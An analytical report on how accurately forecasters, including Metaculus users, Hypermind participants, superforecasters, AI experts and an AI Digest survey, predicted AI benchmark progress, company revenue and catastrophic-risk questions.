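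Mühlbacher and Scoblic replied for Metaculus that May in *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record*. They included every resolved question from any of four AI categories, which gave them 64 yes/no questions and 88 about quantities or dates. (These 64 are a different set from Dillon's, which mixed all three forms.)

| Forecast | Brier score, 64 yes/no questions | CRPS, 88 questions about quantities or dates |
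|---|---|---|
| Community prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| 50%, or an even spread | 0.25 | 0.172 |

Metaculus argued that the 0.237 score came from a small subset of its AI questions and that the right figure was 0.207, which it considered respectable for hard questions. Even a forecaster who knew the exact probability of every event would score worse than 0.207 if those probabilities all lay between about 30% and 70%. Metaculus also ran a simulation in which each of the 64 events happened with exactly the average probability the community had given it. Even then, the community scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. Metaculus concluded that the data could not rule out perfect calibration, so nobody could conclude that the forecasts were near chance.

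That last step doesn't follow, since forecasts can be perfectly calibrated and still uninformative, like saying 50% for every coin toss.

A simple calculation supports Metaculus's case more strongly. Suppose the 64 outcomes had been coin tosses unrelated to the forecasts. A forecast at a distance d from 50% would then have an expected Brier score of 0.25 + d², and the average over 64 independent questions would have a standard deviation of d/8. Whatever the typical size of d, a score of 0.207 is at least 3.3 standard deviations better than expected, so luck is a poor explanation. But if the questions overlapped so much that they were worth only 16 independent ones, that minimum would drop to 1.7, and luck would be harder to dismiss.

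*Metaculus' predictions are much better than low-information priors* reports a community score of 0.210 on AI questions, close to 0.207, and translates it into probabilities. A forecaster would get the same score by giving 54.2% to every question that resolved "yes" and 45.8% to every question that resolved "no". Real forecasts mix confident successes with confident mistakes, but on average the community's forecasts were only slightly on the correct side of 50%.

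Always forecasting 50% is also a weak benchmark, because most proposed developments don't happen by their deadline. About 36.5% of the yes/no questions in Grilo's AI category resolved "yes", and a forecaster who gave that figure every time would have scored 0.232. Nobody knew the figure in advance, but even a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.236, slightly better than the community's 0.237. On that narrower set, then, the community did no better than someone who knew only that most proposed developments miss their deadlines.

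Grilo later broke down the AI scores by how long before resolution the forecast stood:

| Time before resolution | Questions | Community prediction | Metaculus Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 0.198 | 0.128 |
| 1 month | 40 | 0.205 | 0.142 |
| 6 months | 21 | 0.240 | 0.119 |
| 1 year | 13 | 0.254 | 0.107 |

Six months or more ahead, the community prediction was no better, or barely better, than always predicting 50%. This matters for anyone using it to plan a year ahead, but 13 questions is a very small sample. The Metaculus Prediction looks better a year ahead than on the last day, which suggests that the questions in the bottom row differ from the rest.

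"Near chance" therefore fairly describes how uninformative the community prediction was on yes/no questions months in advance, but not the whole record. The Metaculus Prediction did better on those questions. On quantities and dates, the community closed 44% of the gap between an even spread and a perfect score, compared with 17% on yes/no questions. Metaculus estimated that luck would produce a CRPS no better than the even spread less than 0.1% of the time. However, the study did not compare the forecasts with a harder baseline, such as a continuation of recent trends.

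The study's questions also cover many topics besides AI capabilities, including funding for AI companies, legislation, export bans and the popularity of research fields. Metaculus cautioned that a good record across these questions does not guarantee accuracy on any particular AI question. The company was also evaluating its own record, as a commenter pointed out when asking for the data and code. Mühlbacher directed him to the site's data interface and offered to share the code, which he had not yet published.

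### Steinhardt's first contest, 2021 to 2022

Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, wanted forecasts about AI performance that he could check within a year. In August 2021 his research group launched a contest on Hypermind about the best published scores on four benchmarks: MATH, MMLU, Something Something v2 and an adversarial version of CIFAR-10. Something Something v2 tests whether a system can recognise actions in short videos. The CIFAR-10 test, in which a system must recognise small photographs that an adversary has altered to fool it, measures robustness more than general ability.

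Forecasters gave probability distributions for where each benchmark would stand on 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each benchmark's $5,000 prize pool covered all four years. Steinhardt later calculated that, with 60 to 70 participants, this averaged about $80 per person per benchmark, or $20 per forecast.

The first results came in on 30 June 2022:

| Benchmark | Point forecast | Outcome | Position in the forecast distribution |
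|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | Above the 90% interval |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | Above the 90% interval |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | Inside the interval, in the upper part |
| CIFAR-10 with altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% | Inside the interval, in the lower part |

The most striking forecasting error was on the MATH benchmark. The best score was 6.9% when the contest began. Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper noted on the blog Planned Obsolescence in 2023 that the forecasters thought it extremely unlikely that any model would pass 20%. Their point forecasts for the following years were 21%, 31% and 52%. Within ten months, the best score had almost reached the level they expected after nearly four years. In *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, Steinhardt (2022) told a workshop of researchers that progress had been much faster than predicted.

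A calibrated forecaster would see two or more of four independent outcomes fall outside their 90% intervals about 5% of the time. MATH and MMLU both measure language models, so the misses weren't independent, and the true figure is probably higher. Four questions are too few to establish that forecasters generally underestimate progress, especially as they overestimated it on CIFAR-10.

The MATH result also depended on the exact deadline, because Google announced Minerva, which scored 50.3%, on the day the question resolved. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) gives the best score before Minerva as 7%. With a deadline of 29 June, the forecasters' 12.7% would have been too high, and they would have seemed to expect too much progress on mathematics. Their mistake was to assign almost no probability to a sudden jump, and an earlier deadline would have hidden that mistake. The MMLU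 result did not depend on a single day in this way, since DeepMind's Chinchilla had already reached 67.5% in March.

Hypermind's interface limited how wide a distribution could be, so some intervals may have been narrower than forecasters wanted. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who had published his predictions, gave a 40% chance that a more flexible interface would have brought the MMLU result inside his 90% interval. For MATH he had not reached the limit, and he was 90% sure that the result would still have been above his 95th percentile.

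Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record and a special interest in AI, around $2,500 to predict the MATH score in 2026, using software without Hypermind's limits. The 50.3% score, reached four years before that date, was already at about the 75th percentile of their forecast. Better pay and better tools might therefore have reduced the error in the Hypermind forecast, but they probably would not have prevented it.

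Cotra and Piper call the Hypermind participants superforecasters, and so does Steinhardt in one of his rankings. He uses the word for any generalist with a strong record. In its stricter sense, the word refers to people who qualified through particular forecasting tournaments. Hypermind did not require this of its participants, so their failure is weak evidence about superforecasters in the stricter sense.

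Steinhardt himself had expected even less progress. He was astonished that the forecasts put scores on MATH above 50% by 2025, and he wasn't sure his own range would have reached that high. He believed the median machine-learning researcher was even more cautious. At least one person had told his group that MATH was pointless because models had no hope of solving it. But neither he nor other researchers had registered forecasts in advance, so the contest cannot show that researchers would have done worse than the forecasters.

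### The second round, 2022 to 2023

Steinhardt therefore entered the next round in public. Metaculus had opened its own versions of the MATH and MMLU questions under Hypermind's rules, which *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022) reproduces. An unreleased model could count, as long as its score appeared in a paper or an official company announcement. For MATH, a model could write out its working and train on anything except the test problems. For MMLU, it could not have trained specifically on data from the benchmark. Steinhardt would settle ambiguous cases on MATH, which he admitted was "perhaps a bit sketchy" while he was also forecasting the answer.

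Steinhardt prepared his forecasts in an hour with his research group. For MATH, they listed possible improvements, such as a better way to choose among a model's many attempts at a problem, and estimated a gain of about 21 points. They also extrapolated from past progress. The same rate would give 85%, but progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after an early leap, so they assumed 60% of that rate and arrived at 71%. They left a 12% chance that the score would barely change. Steinhardt's first median was 71%, and he raised it to 73% after seeing that the Metaculus median was 74%.

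These were the forecasts for 30 June 2023, as they stood in July 2022:

| Forecaster | MATH median | MMLU median |
|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt | 73% | 82% |
| Metaculus community | 74% | Close to Steinhardt's |
| Hypermind | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Outcome | 69.6% | 86.4% |

The MATH outcome fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast and the MMLU outcome at the 66th. Steinhardt judged that Metaculus had done slightly better than he had, because its forecasts were a little higher and his larger error was on MMLU. Hypermind's forecasters had more time, since their questions stayed open until 14 August, after he had published his forecasts. They did well on MATH, and Steinhardt thought their narrower distribution deserved a better score than his. The MMLU outcome again lay far outside their distribution. He had warned in July that their MMLU median looked too low, since simply combining the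 strengths of Chinchilla and Minerva would have given about 74%.

The comparison between forecasters rests on two questions with the same deadline. Both outcomes came from one model, OpenAI's GPT-4, which scored 86.4% on MMLU itself and 69.6% on MATH after further training. If OpenAI had released it in the autumn, both questions might have resolved much lower and Hypermind might have come out ahead. Steinhardt had moved his MATH forecast towards the Metaculus median and found his MMLU forecast already close to it, so their similar results are not independent successes. A reader of Steinhardt's results asked whether Hypermind's figures included forecasts made in 2021 and never updated, which would explain part of its poor result.

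Because Steinhardt had published his reasoning, he could also check whether he was right for the right reasons. On MATH, he had listed several of the improvements that seem to have mattered, including a larger model, better training and better use of step-by-step solutions. But he had not counted on a larger or better-trained model appearing in time, and he had forgotten that the next model would train on more data in general and might have less specialised mathematical training than Minerva. On MMLU, he had expected general improvements in language models to matter most, and they did. There were so few outcomes that this check is more informative than the percentiles, but his breakdown of the MATH gain is partly guesswork because OpenAI had published little about how it trained GPT-4.

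The rules affected the MATH result too. The same paper reported a method of choosing among answers that added about ten points, but the method's training data broke the contest rules. Soon after the deadline, another paper reported 84.3% for a version of GPT-4 that could run computer code. Readers of Steinhardt's results disagreed about whether such scores should count. One, who had helped collect the human scores for MATH, said that a comment on an earlier Metaculus question had ruled out calculators, and that a short program could solve many of the problems by trying every answer. Another replied that the text of the newer question did not exclude calculators.

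The first round had already raised forecasts for later years. In August 2021, Hypermind's forecasters predicted a score of 52% on MATH for June 2025. Eleven months later, after Minerva, the Metaculus median for the same date was 88% on MATH and 93% on MMLU.

Steinhardt also ranked the participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. He placed its AI experts behind Metaculus and himself but ahead of its superforecasters, and put Hypermind last. He then withdrew his earlier impression, based on hallway conversations, that experts were worse than generalist forecasters. He suspected that experts had put more thought into formal predictions with some money at stake than into those conversations.

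That part of the ranking was provisional because the tournament had asked about MATH and MMLU in 2024 and 2030, so there was no outcome to score in 2023. Steinhardt used the latest Metaculus forecasts for 2024 as a stand-in, reasoning that they had a year's more information and that Metaculus had just done well on two questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the tournament's AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on the two benchmarks.

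## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

When Steinhardt registered his forecasts in July 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) was already running a much larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). From June to October 2022, 169 people forecast threats to humanity from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, over periods from a couple of years to the rest of the century. According to FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the organisers wanted to find out whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether people who forecast the near future well tend to hold particular views about the distant future.

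About half of the participants were superforecasters. The others were experts, typically from academic departments, research laboratories or think tanks, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). Published accounts differ on the exact split. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI risk forecasts with FRI, gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. She almost certainly swapped the two numbers, because her own table shows 88 superforecasters answering a single question. Only about 30 of the experts answered the AI risk questions as AI specialists. The rest worked on other threats or on existential risk in general.

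### Four stages and two kinds of reward

Participants first made their forecasts alone. FRI then put them in online teams made up of only superforecasters or only experts. In the third stage, it merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and they debated the questions and forecast again. Participants could revise their forecasts one last time in the fourth stage, and forecasting ended on 31 October. Because FRI had collected forecasts before the two groups met, it could see how much each group influenced the other's forecasts.

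Each team also wrote a summary of its members' arguments. One team explained that its members disagreed about when advanced AI would arrive mainly because they extrapolated from different periods. Some projected forward from the impressive models of the previous year or two. Others looked back over some 75 years of optimistic predictions about AI, which had often been wrong. Another team warned that most of its members might "drastically underestimate the near-future advances of AI".

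FRI offered rewards for accuracy and prizes for good written reasoning. It could score forecasts for years up to 2030 against what happened, but a prize awarded in 2100 would give participants little incentive. For later years it therefore used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other people's forecasts. Suppose a participant thinks AI has a 5% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, but expects the typical superforecaster to say 0.5% and the typical expert to say 3%. The participant enters all three numbers, and the score depends on the last two.

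The hope behind reciprocal scoring is that someone who understands how careful people reason about a question will also tend to answer it well. Hadshar cites some evidence that people who do well at reciprocal scoring also make more accurate short-range forecasts, but says it is unclear whether this extends to forecasts decades ahead. The method can also reward knowing the other participants. Superforecasters had better reciprocal scores than experts, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters; the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small social group who often discuss forecasts with one another, so they may have known what their colleagues would say.

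### The AI questions

By mid-2025 FRI knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, and it published the scores that September. Four of the 38 were about prominent measures of AI progress. Three of these were about the best score on a benchmark (MATH, MMLU and QuALITY), and the fourth was about when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025, and FRI counted this as resolving the question, although whether it does depends on how one reads the criteria.

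| Question | Probability superforecasters gave to the outcome | Probability AI experts gave to the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold medal by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All three benchmark scores were higher than the forecasters expected. The experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did.

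These percentages need some explanation because a benchmark score can take so many values that the chance of any exact one, such as 89.5%, is practically zero. An analyst can instead use the probability that a forecaster gave to a range around the outcome, or to all results at least as high as the outcome. Participants gave only the values that they thought the answer had a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below, so the analyst has to estimate the rest of the distribution.

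The experts' forecast for MATH shows why FRI's figures are more naturally read as the chance of a score at least as high as the actual one than as the chance of a score in a range around it. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* gives the experts' median for 2024 as 80% and their 95th percentile as 95%, so they saw a 50% chance of a score above 80% and a 5% chance of one above 95%. On a straight line between these two points, the chance falls by three percentage points for each extra point on the benchmark, and FRI's figure of 21.4% would correspond to a score of at least about 89.5%. If the figure instead referred to a range around the actual score, that range would have to be about seven points wide. The calculation is rough, since a group's figure may combine individuals with very different curves.

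On this reading, a calibrated group's probabilities would average about 50% over many questions. Both groups' averages were well below that. The three benchmark results fell at about the 91st, 93rd and 80th percentiles of the superforecasters' distributions, and at about the 79th, 75th and 57th percentiles of the experts'. The experts' forecast for QuALITY was therefore only slightly low. All three results were within both groups' central 90% ranges, whereas in 2022 the MATH and MMLU results had both fallen outside the central 90% ranges of Hypermind's forecasters.

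Steinhardt had worried that the tournament's forecasters would do worse than they did. In August 2023, Metaculus users gave a 50% chance that the best MMLU score in 2024 would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 30% chance that it would exceed the experts'. The superforecasters gave the actual result a 7.2% probability, which suggests that it fell just below their 95th percentile.

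If the four outcomes were independent, a calibrated group would give them an average probability of 9.7% or less about one time in a thousand, and 24.6% or less about 4% of the time. This suggests that the forecasters expected too little progress, but the Olympiad question weakens the evidence. It asked for a date and had resolved only because the event came early, a problem it shares with the date questions in Dillon's review of Metaculus.

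The three benchmark questions are a fairer test because they had fixed deadlines. Superforecasters assigned the outcomes an average probability of 12%, and experts 30%. If the forecasts were well calibrated and the outcomes independent, averages that low would occur about 0.8% of the time for superforecasters and 12% for experts. These figures overstate the evidence, because the same few language models set records on several benchmarks, so the outcomes were not independent. The evidence that superforecasters underestimated progress is therefore fairly good, but three benchmark results are too few to show that AI experts did.

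### What the forecasters knew

The first-stage forecasts help explain the superforecasters' errors. At that stage, their 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was only 55%. Minerva had just reached 50.3%, but the superforecasters had apparently not taken this into account. The median date for first-stage forecasts was in July, only weeks after Google announced the result, and Steinhardt acknowledges that some people may have run out of time. The AI experts' forecasts were much higher from the start, perhaps because they had already heard about the result.

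By the final stage, the superforecasters had raised their forecasts considerably. At least one participant cited Steinhardt's account of how badly Hypermind's forecasters had done on MATH as a warning not to underestimate future progress. The superforecasters' final forecasts accounted for the jump that had already happened but still underestimated further progress.

Some participants may have known benchmark results before they were published. A tournament participant who read Steinhardt's results said they had declined to answer the MMLU question because they knew GPT-4's score many months before the public did. We don't know whether anyone else had such knowledge and used it. An expert group's lead on a benchmark can therefore reflect access to unpublished results as well as a better understanding of the field.

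Discussion did not always help the experts. The tournament asked how much the computing for the most expensive AI training run would cost. Cotra reports in *Language models surprised us* that the experts and superforecasters both ended up expecting only about $100 million to $180 million in 2030. In 2023, she thought the largest run would probably pass $1 billion by 2025. One of her readers looked up the earlier stages and found that the experts had started with much higher forecasts than the superforecasters and lowered them after the two groups talked, while the superforecasters raised theirs only a little. Teams that argued for low forecasts said that costs had been stable at around $10 million for some years and that large companies were cutting their spending.

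*XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* converts the tournament's answers into annual growth in spending. The superforecasters' answers imply 6% to 11% a year and the experts' answers 6% to 20%, while Epoch AI used 34% to 91% in its own model. The 2030 question is still open. Anyone who runs a similar tournament should keep and score the first-stage forecasts, because otherwise nobody can tell whether discussion made the experts more accurate or only moved them closer to the superforecasters.

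### Accuracy across all subjects

The 38 resolved questions also covered biological weapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. Across all 38, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, about the gap between the median participant and one at the 57th percentile. The difference was not statistically significant.

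The experts' lead on AI is compatible with this because so few of the questions were about AI. If the AI experts beat the superforecasters by half a standard deviation on each of the four questions in the table, the superforecasters could make up the difference by doing just 0.06 standard deviations better on each of the other 34. The comparison also pools experts from different fields, so a biologist's score on biological weapons counts towards the experts' result but doesn't measure how well AI specialists forecast AI.

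On climate technology, the superforecasters were closer to the truth:

| Outcome in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, in tonnes a year | 320,000 | 600,000 | 10,000 |

Both groups expected too much progress on these technologies, and the experts expected more than the superforecasters did. The experts also expected faster progress on AI, where their forecasts were more accurate as a result. They may have done better on AI because specialists are more optimistic about technologies in their own field, rather than because they better understand how technologies develop. That optimism would make their forecasts worse when progress is slow. Two climate questions and four AI questions are too few to test this,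 but the pattern is a reason not to assume that experts will keep their lead if AI progress slows.

FRI also surveyed a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median tournament participant. That would put them at about the 3rd percentile of participants. An educated person without the experience of the superforecasters or experts therefore could not easily have matched either group. The exercise can't show how much of the gap came from skill and how much from the months participants spent on the questions.

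Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups of participants. An organiser with a limited budget would probably have gained more from combining several independent forecasts than from choosing between superforecasters and experts. On AI, however, most participants' forecasts were too low, so the median was too low as well.

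### Why simple rules did so well

Individual participants did not beat either a no-change forecast or a forecast that extended the current trend. The median forecast did better than individual participants, with weak evidence that it beat the no-change forecast, but it did not beat the trend forecast.

This result reflects less badly on the forecasters than it seems to. FRI points out that many of the questions were about unlikely events, which then didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. On a short list of rare events, the no-change rule can beat good forecasters by luck. For example, if there are twenty yes/no questions about unrelated disasters, each with a true chance of 2%, there is a 67% chance that none of the disasters happens. The rule, which gives each disaster a 0% chance, would then get a perfect score and beat a forecaster who knew the true chances. The forecaster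 would score better only if at least one disaster happened, and would then be much more useful.

The no-change rule would have done badly on AI. It would have predicted a best MATH score of 50.3% for 2024, but GPT-4 had already reached 69.6% by mid-2023. Extending the trend is not much easier, because a straight line through Minerva's jump passes 100% well before mid-2024, and the forecast would depend on how an analyst chose to flatten the line. The success of simple rules across all 38 questions is therefore not evidence that they could have predicted the benchmark scores.

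### Accuracy and beliefs about risk

The tournament's best-known results are its forecasts of catastrophe. It defined an AI catastrophe as one in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the human population to below 5,000. The groups disagreed widely, and those who did best at reciprocal scoring gave lower numbers:

| Median forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts | Top fifth of superforecasters at reciprocal scoring | Top fifth of AI experts at reciprocal scoring |
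|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% | 1.82% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% | 0.088% | 0.24% |

This would be a reason to believe the lower numbers if doing well at reciprocal scoring were a sign of good judgement, but the top fifths include only five AI experts and 16 superforecasters, and the superforecasters may have been helped by their familiarity with one another. Scores on resolved questions are a more direct test of judgement. In 2025, FRI divided the participants into four equal groups by their accuracy on the 38 questions and compared the groups' median risk estimates. It also checked whether accuracy was correlated with estimates of each type of long-run risk. All the correlations were close to zero and none was statistically significant.

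So forecasters' accuracy had almost no correlation with how worried they were about catastrophe, and these scores don't support either side of the debate. That doesn't prove that judgement about the near future is unrelated to judgement about the distant future, though. With about 160 people, a correlation has to be larger than about 0.15 to stand out from chance. Scores based on 38 questions are also a noisy measure of skill, which makes any correlation look smaller than it is. If only a quarter of the variation in scores reflected lasting differences in skill, a true correlation of 0.3 would show up as 0.15.

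The short-run questions may also have been about the wrong things. Participants who were most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future. If worried and unworried people agree about what will happen in the next two years, the outcomes can't favour either side.

The experts' lead on AI benchmarks gives some support to their view that AI will advance quickly, but their higher risk estimates also reflected a disagreement with the superforecasters about what would follow. After the tournament, FRI asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that could cheaply replace human labour entirely or bring about a similarly profound change, would arrive by 2070. On that assumption, the superforecasters' median probability of human extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%.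 (The starting figures differ from those in the table because not everyone answered this survey.) The experts' estimate was about nine times the superforecasters' before the assumption and six times as high after it. Most of the disagreement therefore remained when both groups assumed the same arrival date, and benchmark results can't resolve that part.

### The questions due in 2030

The next large group of questions resolves in 2030, including questions on the cost of green hydrogen, the share of electricity from sun and wind, labour force participation in rich countries, and the share of American GDP from software and information services. Some of the answers may show whether fast progress on AI benchmarks has had large effects on the economy, which the questions resolved so far could not show. On another question, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will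 affirm that artificial general intelligence exists by 2030, and AI experts gave 9%.

Another question, with no fixed deadline, is when a single AI system will meet four conditions. It must reliably pass a two-hour conversation test against judges who are trying to expose it, answer questions well across many fields, and solve programming problems at the level of a job interview. It must also learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from no more than 100 hours of play. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters' median date was 2060, with a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120, and the AI experts' median was 2046, with an interval from 2029 to 2100. If such a system appears before 2035, the date will fall outside the superforecasters' interval, but any date from then until 2100 would fall within both groups' intervals.

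Some of these forecasts come from very few AI experts. Nine answered the question about the four conditions, and five answered the one about Bostrom. The median of five answers is the third-highest, so one person changing their mind can move it a long way. A wide gap between experts and superforecasters on these questions may partly reflect which experts chose to answer.

The tournament also asked for the best MATH and MMLU scores in 2030, but the answers will probably be uninformative. On Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*, users later expected a best score of about 97% by 2025, which leaves almost no room for further progress. A forecaster who expected steady improvement and one who expected a sudden leap could both have predicted a 2030 score close to 100%.

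## One-year surveys for 2025 and 2026

In late 2024, when many people were asking whether AI progress had hit a wall, AI Digest opened a survey with eleven questions about where AI would stand on 31 December 2025, a much shorter horizon than the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament's. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that the survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents after filtering. Adam Binksmith directs AI Digest. Romeo Dean and Eli Lifland, who had also forecast in Hypermind's first contest, work at the AI Futures Project, which is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and progress speeds up sharply.

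AI Digest recruited respondents mainly through posts on X and its newsletter. According to Epoch AI, which analysed the results with the organisers, 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every cognitive task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three-quarters put the chance of this turning out extremely badly for humanity above 10%. If these respondents underestimated progress, general scepticism about AI is probably not the reason.

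### What the 2025 survey got right and wrong

The survey used two benchmarks that the earlier contests had not. RE-Bench, built by METR, has seven open-ended machine-learning problems, such as making a piece of code run faster. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting code, and 1 means matching an engineer's reference solution, so a better solution scores above 1. Cybench has 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions.

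| Question | Value at the time of the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 (0.61 after o3) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OpenAI raises its cybersecurity risk level to medium | Low | 60% chance | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its risk level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to high | Medium | 30% chance | Yes |
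| OpenAI raises its model autonomy risk level to medium | Low | 65% chance | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its persuasion risk level to high | Medium | 40% chance | None (OpenAI dropped the category) |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

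"After o3" refers to a model that OpenAI announced while the survey was open.

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, although the RE-Bench outcome covers only five of the seven tasks. Epoch AI also called the OSWorld forecast fairly close, but the best known score was then 66.3%. The later correction to 72.6% doubled the error, from 6.3 points to 12.6.

A "no change" forecast from the values before o3 would have missed by 26 to 48 points on the four benchmarks scored in percentages, while the crowd's largest miss was 20. On SWE-bench Verified, the crowd missed by 7 points, and a "no change" forecast from o3's 71.7% would have missed by only 9. The organisers did not count o3's score, however, because they understood it to be the best of five attempts at each problem.

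Respondents forecast too high a score on SWE-bench Verified, though their reasons were plausible. Some pointed out that AI companies work hard to improve their scores on this benchmark, and others argued that benchmark scores usually approach the maximum quickly once they start to climb. However, the median forecast of 88% was slightly higher than the 87% of problems that at least one of the models Epoch AI had tested could solve.

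On Cybench, many respondents thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores that might suggest their models were dangerous. The organisers also gave them an outdated best score of 35%, not knowing that the US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1 model. Respondents expected a gain of 27 points. Adding that to 45% would have given a forecast of 72% and halved the error.

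The questions about risk levels came from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's system for rating how dangerous its models could be. The median forecasts were on the correct side of 50% for cybersecurity and autonomy but not for weapons. Many respondents doubted that a model could devise a novel threat, but a model could also meet OpenAI's definition of "high" by giving meaningful help to someone with only basic training. Epoch AI judges that GPT-5.2 met that condition. Across the three resolved questions, the median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 for always forecasting 50%, but three questions are too few to show that the forecasters lacked skill.

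### The revenue miss

The crowd's largest underestimate, in proportion to the outcome, was of revenue, which came out at almost double the forecast. The question was about annualised revenue, meaning a month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Some respondents may have forecast revenue for the whole year instead, which for a fast-growing company is lower than annualised revenue at the end of the year. Epoch AI read the 33 explanations that respondents wrote and found that nine clearly referred to annualised revenue, two clearly referred to the full year, and the rest were too vague to tell. Anyone who simply multiplied the survey's starting figure would have reached the same answer under either reading.

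The $4.7 billion starting figure was a bigger problem because it included an OpenAI figure from August 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that the total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have produced about $22 billion from that higher base, so the outdated figure may explain roughly two-fifths of the error. The rest came from underestimating growth, which was about 4.8-fold.

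The survey's background text may also have held forecasts down. It mentioned OpenAI's projection of $11.6 billion in revenue during 2025. The organisers warned that this implied a higher annualised figure by December, but a respondent who simply added a few billion for the other two companies would still have been close to the median.

But respondents overestimated how much public concern would grow. The polling company Gallup asks Americans each month to name the country's most important problem, and the median forecast was that the share naming computers or technology would more than quadruple. It rose by about half. Some people who forecast a share above 5% expected job losses and worries about AI safety to raise it. Epoch AI suspects that many others just picked a small round number.

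### What happened when OpenAI announced o3

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, about three weeks after the survey opened, and reported that it did much better than any earlier model on several benchmarks. The survey therefore collected forecasts for the same deadline before and after a large surprise. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 138 of the 413 people on the survey's leaderboard had forecast before the announcement and 275 after it.

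The effect was clearest on FrontierMath, where o3 raised the best reported score from 2% to 24%. Epoch AI says the median forecast was around 30% too low before o3 and around 10% too high after it. These must be percentage points, because Binksmith and colleagues report that o3's score had already passed the earlier median. The two medians were therefore roughly 11% and 51%.

Pooling these two groups produced the nearly perfect median of 40%. Most forecasts in the earlier group were far too low, while those in the later group, which was about twice as large, tended to be somewhat too high. If AI Digest had closed the survey on 19 December, FrontierMath would probably have been the crowd's worst benchmark forecast.

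The later group seems to have overreacted a little. The reported score rose by 22 points and the median forecast by about 40, which implies that people also expected faster progress from then on. They expected a further gain of 27 points during 2025, and the actual gain was about 17. Part of that difference comes from measurement, because the 24% was OpenAI's own result and the outcome used Epoch AI's tests, which often gave lower scores. Even so, the later median was only about a third as far from the outcome as the earlier one, which was made before the 24% was reported.

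This is weaker evidence than an experiment in which the same people forecast twice. The January respondents may have differed from the early December ones, perhaps because they followed AI news less closely or came from another part of the organisers' network. The organisers also updated the survey's reference scores several weeks after it opened, so later respondents saw different figures. Some respondents reasoned from the old figure of 55% on SWE-bench Verified, probably because they answered before the update.

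The o3 announcement also affected the rankings. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project came 41st overall but 8th among those who forecast before it. Only eight of the top 41 therefore came from the earlier group, which made up a third of the field and would have had about 14 of those places in a proportional split. Organisers who keep a survey open for weeks should record when each forecast arrived and rank people against others who had the same information.

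### Short and long timelines

Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. The group with longer timelines had a slightly better average accuracy score on the five benchmarks (0.059 against −0.014), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.39).

That result, based on only five outcomes, does not show that the two groups are equally good. Higher forecasts would have helped on some questions, such as Cybench, where the crowd was too low, and hurt on others, such as SWE-bench Verified. A statistical test that compares several hundred people can't make up for the small number of outcomes, because everyone was scored on the same five.

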